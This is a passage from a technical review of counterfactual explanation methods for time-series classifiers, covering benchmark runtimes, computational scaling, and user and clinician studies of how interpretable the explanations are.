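| BasicMotions | 6 | 600 | 0.7 | 8.2 | 121 | 73 |
| Epilepsy | 3 | 621 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 128 | 153 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 3 | 945 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 118 | 1,171 |
| NATOPS | 24 | 1,224 | Timed out | 9.1 | 147 | 595 |
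| ArticularyWordRecognition | 9 | 1,296 | 9.3 | 30 | 294 | Timed out |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 6 | 5,376 | 8.3 | 12 | 286 | Timed out |
| Cricket | 6 | 7,182 | 28 | 11 | 357 | Timed out |
| StandWalkJump | 4 | 10,000 | 12 | 13 | 423 | Timed out |
| Heartbeat | 61 | 24,705 | Timed out | 23 | 1,009 | Timed out |
| EigenWorms | 6 | Over 100,000 | 128 | 69 | Timed out | Timed out |

Finding the nearest unlike neighbour never took more than 0.34 seconds. At the average time per signal on NATOPS, explaining all 180 test signals would take 27 minutes with CoMTE, more than seven hours with TSEvo and about 30 hours with Wachter's method.

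TSEvo is slow even on tiny series, but its running time grows slowly with series size. NATOPS signals have 77 times as many feature points as PenDigits series, yet TSEvo took only 1.7 times as long on them. This fits a search whose number of queries doesn't depend on series length. If TSEvo ran for its default 500 generations, or about 25,000 queries, each NATOPS query averaged around 6 milliseconds, including the time spent producing and ranking candidates.

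PenDigits and Libras have two channels, so for each donor series CoMTE can swap only the first channel, the second, or both. Testing these three options should take a fraction of a second, but CoMTE took more than five seconds. Its hill climbing restarts at random and probably tests the same swaps many times.

The SETS times exclude shapelet mining. In Bahri and colleagues' solar-flare test, mining took four hours, or about 12 seconds for each of the 1,221 counterfactuals. Generating only one counterfactual would still require the full four hours of mining.

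### Why SETS fails with many channels

If editing one channel at a time doesn't flip the prediction, SETS tries every combination of channels. NATOPS has nearly 17 million combinations, and testing them all at one millisecond each would take 4.7 hours, which exceeds the one-hour limit. Each extra channel doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all for Heartbeat, which has 61 channels, would take about 73 million years at the same speed.

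Series length is a much smaller problem than the number of channels. EigenWorms series have nearly 90 times as many feature points as NATOPS signals, but they have only six channels and therefore 63 channel combinations, and SETS finished in about two minutes. Paredes Cetina and colleagues also got no results from SETS on NATOPS when they tested CONFETTI on a recent Apple laptop.

A simple remedy would be to limit combinations to three channels, which would leave 2,324 combinations on NATOPS and take 2.3 seconds at the same speed. SETS would then fail, though quickly, on any series that needs edits to four or more channels.

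### Is Wachter's method cheap or expensive?

In the benchmark, Wachter's method, which uses optimisation, timed out on six of the 13 datasets. Where TSEvo, an evolutionary method, could finish, Wachter's method was slower on every dataset with more than 600 feature points. Schlegel and Seidl, by contrast, rate optimisation methods as needing little computation and evolutionary methods as needing a lot.

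Most of the conflict probably comes from the code. Kan and colleagues used Delaney and colleagues' implementation of Wachter's method and describe no change to it. In the Native Guide experiments, that implementation used Nelder-Mead, an optimiser that doesn't use gradients. Nelder-Mead keeps a set of candidates, compares their losses, and usually replaces only the worst one in each iteration. The set has one more candidate than there are values to adjust, so a NATOPS signal, which has 1,224 values, needs 1,225 candidate series before the first iteration. Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss for all 1,224 values in one backward pass.

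The measured times fit this explanation. NATOPS series have 6.8 times as many feature points as RacketSports series, and Wachter's method took 47 times as long on them, so the time grew roughly with the square of the size. But size isn't the only influence. The method took twice as long on UWaveGestureLibrary as on NATOPS, even though the series are smaller. The standard deviation on NATOPS was 845 seconds, larger than the average, so some searches were evidently far harder than others.

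If the benchmark used Nelder-Mead, its times are weak evidence of how fast a true gradient search runs. The optimiser may also have caused some of the faint changes around the GunPoint zigzag, which would otherwise look like a side effect of gradient steps.

Gradient search can still require a lot of computation when the classifier's weights are unavailable. According to *Counterfactual Instances*, Alibi's documentation for a widely used version of Wachter's method, the software uses automatic differentiation to speed up the search with a TensorFlow model, but estimates the gradient numerically with a black-box model. Seldon, the company behind Alibi, publishes code for this estimate that shifts every value once up and once down, which makes 2,448 altered copies of a NATOPS signal for each step.

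By default, Alibi allows ten rounds of adjusting the distance weight, with up to 1,000 steps in each round. With estimated gradients, 10,000 steps would put over 24 million series through the classifier. At a millisecond each, this would take 6.8 hours, although running the series in batches could shorten it a lot. With backpropagation, 10,000 steps at an assumed three milliseconds each would take 30 seconds. Early stopping usually shortens both searches.

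In their survey, Schlegel and Seidl rate optimisation methods as needing little computation, but they count CoMTE among these methods, and it took between 5 and 69 seconds in the benchmark. They describe instance-based methods as typically fast, yet their table rates them as needing more computation than optimisation methods. The benchmark timings showed the reverse, with the unedited neighbour fastest and Native Guide also quick on univariate data. A low rating is reasonable for gradient search on a neural network with accessible weights, but not for every method that minimises a loss.

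### Paying for training in advance

A learned policy does most of its computation during training. After training, Li and colleagues' policy needs only milliseconds per series. They compared its running time with those of Wachter's method, TimeX, Info-CELS and Glacier on the same hardware. The baselines' total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of test series.

The baselines took less total time on small test sets such as Coffee, ECG200 and GunPoint, which have 28 to 150 series. The policy was competitive and often faster on medium-sized sets, and it took the least total time on the largest, including FordA, Wafer and FreezerRegularTrain, which have 1,320 to 2,850 series.

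But the training time in this comparison covers only the reinforcement learning. It excludes the autoencoder, which must be trained before the policy, and Li and colleagues tried four autoencoders per dataset before choosing one. The version of Glacier they tested also uses an autoencoder, and its total covers only the search. Wachter's method needs no autoencoder, so the comparison understates the policy's computing time relative to Wachter's.

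The number of series at which training pays for itself is easy to derive. Suppose training takes $P$ seconds, the old method takes $b$ seconds per series and the trained one takes $a$. The totals are equal when $P + Na = Nb$, so

$$N = \frac{P}{b - a}$$

As a hypothetical example, if training takes 1,000 seconds and saves 10 seconds per series, it saves time overall only after 100 series. If training the autoencoder takes another 500 seconds, that number rises to 150. If the trained method isn't faster per series, training never saves time.

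Whether training saves time depends as much on the alternative method as on the training time. If training took the same hypothetical 1,000 seconds and each series then took negligible time, it would save time overall after seven NATOPS series compared with TSEvo, but only after about 110 compared with CoMTE.

TimeX++ also needs training before it can generate counterfactuals quickly. Zheng and colleagues report training times of roughly 3 to 15 minutes per fold (one split of the data), increasing with the number of classes. Once trained, the generator was over 100 times as fast as AB-CF, the fastest baseline, which swaps in informative windows until the class changes. The number of series needed to make up for the training time depends on how long AB-CF takes per series. If AB-CF took 10 seconds, 15 minutes of training would be made up after about 90 series. If it took a tenth of a second,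 that would require about 9,000.

Query counts are more useful than running times when the classifier is slow or each query costs money. The policy trains for 50,000 steps, and its published algorithm runs the classifier twice per step, once on the original and once on the candidate. This takes 100,000 queries, as many as four TSEvo searches at the default setting. Native Guide needs at most about 150 queries for a GunPoint series, so the policy would have to explain more than 650 series before it used fewer queries than Native Guide.

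Replacing the classifier means retraining the policy, which learned from the old classifier's outputs. The autoencoder learned only from the data and can be reused, as can the shapelets in SETS. In the invented example, a team that updates its classifier every week and explains 50 series between updates would never save enough time to make up for the time spent on training.

### When the wait matters

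An engineer investigating one failed machine can leave a search running overnight, so even an hour per counterfactual may be acceptable. A doctor looking at a recording with a patient in the room might wait nine seconds but not ten minutes. Speed matters even more when users want to forbid certain edits and search again, because they have to wait after each change.

Large audits are slow even with moderately fast methods. For 10,000 signals like those in NATOPS, CoMTE would need about 25 hours and TSEvo 17 days. Each series is a separate task, so 17 computers could finish the TSEvo audit in about a day. Extra computers help less with live monitoring if every alarm needs an immediate explanation, because they don't speed up a single search whose steps run one after another.

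Faster hardware helps some methods more than others. If computing time grows with the square of the number of feature points, a computer ten times as fast can handle about three times as many points in the same time. When SETS has to try every combination of channels, that computer can handle only three more channels.

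## Why are the results hard for people to read, and do they help?

A counterfactual is of little use if people can't tell what changed, even if it takes only milliseconds to compute. People usually read one by plotting the altered series over the original, but changes too small to see on the plot may alter the classifier's prediction.

### Changes too small to see

Wachter's method can alter all 150 steps of a GunPoint series while changing only two of them visibly. Kan and colleagues therefore count a change only if it is at least 0.25% of the original series' range:

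$$\frac{1}{mt} \sum_{c=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\lvert x'_{c,i} - x_{c,i} \rvert \ge 0.0025\,(\max x - \min x)\,\bigr]$$

In one such case, an even lower threshold of 0.1% still reduced the share of changed steps from 1.0 to 0.013, leaving only steps 50 and 82.

The 0.25% comes from the size of a plot, not from tests on people. A default figure in Matplotlib, a common plotting library, is 4.8 inches high, or 1,440 pixels at 300 dots per inch, so 0.25% of the height is less than four pixels. Kan and colleagues give the default line width as two pixels. There could still be a gap of one or two pixels between lines that thin, but in print the gap would be only about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

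Ignoring tiny changes brings the score closer to what a reader sees, but those changes may still affect the classifier's output. Suppose a series spans 4 units, so that the threshold is 0.01, and a linear classifier gives every step a weight of 1. Changes just below the threshold at 148 steps can together move the output by almost 1.5, as much as a spike of that height at a single step.

The sensitivity test undoes the changes that a reader can't see and runs the classifier again. If the class flips back, the counterfactual depended on those changes. The nearest unlike neighbour and SETS did well on this test, as did CoMTE on multivariate data, while Wachter's method and TSEvo did badly. Kan and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly because methods that copy real values make fewer tiny changes.

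The plot of one of TSEvo's GunPoint counterfactuals is misleading because a change at step 35 is invisible. Undoing that change alone returns the series to its original class, but a reader would assume that the visible edits, on the falling edge and near the end of the series, caused the class change. Those edits may also be necessary, but they are not enough on their own.

The published results are rankings, so they don't show how often each method fails. Before drawing anything, software could check whether the cleaned-up series keeps its new class. If it does, the software could show that version. If not, it could plot the differences separately on a magnified scale.

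### Scattered edits, unfamiliar signals and too many channels

Kan and colleagues found the scattered edits in TSEvo's counterfactual for GunPoint series 105 hard to understand, but this was their own judgement. They also assumed, without testing, that people see two edits as one when only a few unchanged steps separate them.

Most people can tell whether an edited photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, but few can judge an edited recording of the heart's electrical activity in the same way. Researchers often assert that time series are unintuitive, and there is a little evidence about who struggles with them. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) asked 20 technically trained people to predict a classifier's outputs. Those who said they were more used to reading time-series plots did better (a correlation of 0.51), while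 familiarity with machine learning was barely correlated with performance (0.09). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that the main difficulty is reading the curves.

More channels mean more curves to compare. Even a standard heart recording has 12 channels, called leads, and each lead had 4,096 time steps in the data that *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) used. SHAP scores each of these 49,152 values, while UniCoMTE, a successor to CoMTE that can swap stretches of individual leads, changed 2.93 segments on average. The researchers treat this smaller number as proof that UniCoMTE's explanations are easier to understand, much as CoMTE allowed three channels without a penalty. But the comparison only counts features and doesn't involve any readers. Some of the clinicians who later rated the explanations wanted more segments swapped to make the resulting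 waveform clearer.

### Can people predict the classifier better?

In forward simulation, a common test of explanations, people study the explanations and then predict the classifier's output for new series. For *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024), Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues ran this test with 65 volunteers, all students or researchers in informatics, whom they randomly divided into three groups.

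For each dataset, every group studied six prototypes, which are real series typical of their class. One group saw only these. Another also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, made with Native Guide. The third group saw both and had a tool for editing individual values, which updated the predicted class, the classifier's confidence and the counterfactual after every edit. Participants then guessed the classifier's output for ten real series per dataset, for up to three datasets, and couldn't look back at the examples.

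| Material | ItalyPowerDemand (%) | Chinatown (%) | Car Charging (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9 | 81.3 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2 | 76.2 | 55.7 | 64.0 |

Counterfactuals did not help overall, and the group with the most material did worst. The differences could be due to chance, since each group had only about 16 to 24 people on each dataset and their scores varied widely.

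Much of the gap also comes from Car Charging, which records power demand at a charging station for electric vehicles. The classifier correctly told weekends from weekdays only 57% of the time on this dataset. Participants had to predict its output, not the true day, but a classifier that weak may not follow any rule a person could learn. On the other two datasets combined, the prototype group scored 73%, the counterfactual group 72% and the editing-tool group 68%.

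Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that some people may have discovered a useful rule of thumb and then dropped it when they found exceptions with the editing tool, even though a rule that works for 80% of series is better than none. On Chinatown, for instance, several participants looked for a sharp dip at the start of the day. All three groups also spent about 16 minutes on the task, so those with more material had less time for each part of it.

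The test may also favour prototypes because it used only real series, many of which probably lie far from the decision boundary, while a counterfactual shows how the output changes near it. Asking participants which of two edits would change a given series' predicted class would test more directly what people are meant to learn from counterfactuals.

### What clinicians thought

For UniCoMTE, seven clinicians specialising in cardiology assessed counterfactuals for recordings with one of six heart abnormalities. Each plot showed the original recording in black and the counterfactual, which the classifier labelled normal, in red. The clinicians rated how much the explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful).

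The average rating was 3.69. Explanations for right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, did best with 4.04. Those for sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, did worst with 3.11, and the clinicians disagreed about them. Four recordings received mostly negative ratings:

- In two cases of sinus bradycardia, the heart rate was still about 50 beats per minute in the supposedly normal version.
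- A third counterfactual contained flat or distorted stretches, probably copied from a recording with a detached lead.
- The fourth was meant to remove a left bundle branch block, but introduced a different abnormality.

These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence. The clinicians didn't rate any other kind of explanation for comparison or try to predict the classifier's output, and the acknowledgements list one of the paper's authors among the participants. An explanation can also make the textbook signs of a disease clearer without showing what the classifier relies on.

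Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, interviewed three practitioners whose experience reading ECGs ranged from three to more than 40 years. The practitioners expected a counterfactual for a heart attack to change the leads that record the affected part of the heart, and were concerned when it changed others. But they said the unexpected regions sometimes contained subtle features they might have overlooked.

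Mozolewski and colleagues describe interviews by Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) in which clinicians preferred feature scores, like those in a saliency map, because they could take them in at a glance. However, the clinicians worried that the scores were too simple. They thought counterfactuals offered deeper insight but might be irrelevant because they describe hypothetical patients. The interviews were about AI in healthcare generally, so they don't show which explanation works better for a time series.

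### Do the usual measures match people's opinions?

Researchers often measure closeness, sparsity and plausibility instead of asking people to judge the explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution on tabular data. They compared seven standard measures with ratings from 167 people for 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

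Six of the seven measures had almost no correlation with the combined rating across all the data. The seventh, the trust score, compares a counterfactual's distance to its new class with its distance to the nearest other class, and its correlation was only 0.31. Combining measures rarely helped, and most models that predicted the ratings from the measures did worse than always guessing the average.

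The results also varied between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, 1 is the best rating on the scale printed in the paper, so the correlations would mean the opposite unless they reversed the scores before calculating them. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

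Time series could give different results, since a reader sees a curve instead of a short table. But the study is a good reason not to assume that methods with better benchmark scores produce explanations people find better.

### Should the change be something a person could do?

Chukwu and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on small edits that flip a prediction and neglected whether anyone could carry them out. For example, a patient can walk more or eat differently but can't reshape their heartbeat recording. The researchers want counterfactuals to be interventions over time, in which each change can affect what comes later.

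Suppose a patient's blood glucose readings are (6, 7, 12, 10, 8) and a classifier raises an alarm if any reading is above 11. The smallest edit that prevents the alarm lowers only the third reading, to 11, but a patient can't change one reading on its own. A smaller meal might lower the last three readings by 2, 1.5 and 1, giving (6, 7, 10, 8.5, 7). The patient could bring about this change, although it is 4.5 times as large under L1.

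The search should therefore be over actions instead of series. In the formulation that Chukwu and colleagues take from Karimi and colleagues, it becomes

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; \mathrm{cost}(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x_a) = y'$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of actions open to this person and $x_a$ is the series that would follow from action $a$. The cost is now the effort of changing a meal, not the distance between two curves. The difficulty is in calculating $x_a$, which takes a causal model of how meals affect glucose. Such models are often unavailable, and a wrong one would produce bad advice that looks well founded.

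This argument is convincing for counterfactuals meant as advice, but even a feasible change won't help the patient if the classifier misclassifies the new series.

It is much less convincing when the aim is to describe the classifier. Although the two bradycardia counterfactuals do not show what a healthy heart looks like, they show that the classifier will label a recording normal at 50 beats per minute. Li and colleagues think that inconsistent labels in the data often cause failures of this kind, which an engineer would want to know. A method that allowed only medically sensible changes would have hidden the problem. Chukwu and colleagues themselves accept that a technique that works well for debugging may mislead people who want advice.

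Their experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that random noise easily undoes many counterfactuals, which matters if a patient follows the advice imperfectly. But the noise was independent at each time step, whereas a skipped walk or a larger meal would shift several consecutive readings together. The experiment also involved no patients or clinicians, so the claim that feasible counterfactuals would serve people better remains untested.

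### Highlighting the change

All three practitioners interviewed by Mozolewski and colleagues preferred a single counterfactual with the important regions highlighted, which they said took less effort to read than several drawn together. They also wanted to choose which diagnosis to compare with, so a system could still offer alternatives. One suggested showing a single representative beat on a general ward, a brief reason for the alarm in an emergency department, and several scenarios in a specialist clinic.

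Highlighting selected changes is especially necessary when the edit is large. The sparsest version of the method in that study still changed 78% of the signal, so colouring every changed value would have marked most of the plot. But highlighting only part of an edit can mislead readers in the same way as invisible changes if the predicted class also depends on the unhighlighted part. Restoring the original values outside the highlighted regions and rerunning the classifier would show whether the class depends on them.

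### Simplifying the curve

Another option is to replace the curve with a few straight lines. The Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, for example, draws a line from the first point to the last and finds the point furthest from it. If that point is further away than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm keeps it, splits the curve there, and repeats these steps on both parts.

*Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) tested four simplification algorithms on 28 UCR datasets with convolutional networks. The best one kept an average of 22% of the points and preserved 95% of the predictions. On GunPointAgeSpan, a newer version of GunPoint, about five straight lines were enough for a series of 150 steps.

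To test whether simplified curves were easier to learn from, the researchers showed them to GPT-4.1, a language model, rather than to people. The model predicted the classifier's outputs best when the curves kept an average of 39% of their points. The curves were ordinary series, not counterfactuals, which may be harder to simplify. Straightening out a small bump could easily change the class of a counterfactual close to the decision boundary, so every simplified version would have to be run through the classifier again.

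### Putting it into words

Martí-Pérez and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 plots of three prototypes per class and had it write short rules for telling the classes apart, using terms such as "sharp drop" and "plateau". Each of their 20 participants predicted the classifier's output for ten series using only prototypes, and for ten series from another dataset using both prototypes and rules.

Agreement with the classifier rose from 78% to 86% overall, but nearly all the gain was on the Chinatown dataset, where it rose from 80% to 93%. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, agreement rose only from 77% to 79%, while average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. Words can therefore make people much more confident without making them much more accurate, which would be dangerous in a hospital.

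The study didn't include counterfactuals, but they may be easier to describe in words than a whole class, because each one is a specific edit. If an edit changes a series from Point to Gun, the description might be "a small bump appears before the hand rises". The software could check this by adding only the bump to the original series and seeing whether the classifier's output changes to Gun.

### Letting people edit the series

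Editing lets people test their own ideas about the classifier instead of relying on the one change an algorithm chose. Someone who suspects that the GunPoint plateau doesn't matter can flatten it and see whether the label changes. The only user test of editing covered here is the 2024 study, in which the group with the editing tool scored lowest. Håvardstun and colleagues think such a tool needs motivated users who will spend more time with it. An engineer investigating a faulty classifier might well spend that time, but the study's participants had about 16 minutes for three unfamiliar datasets.
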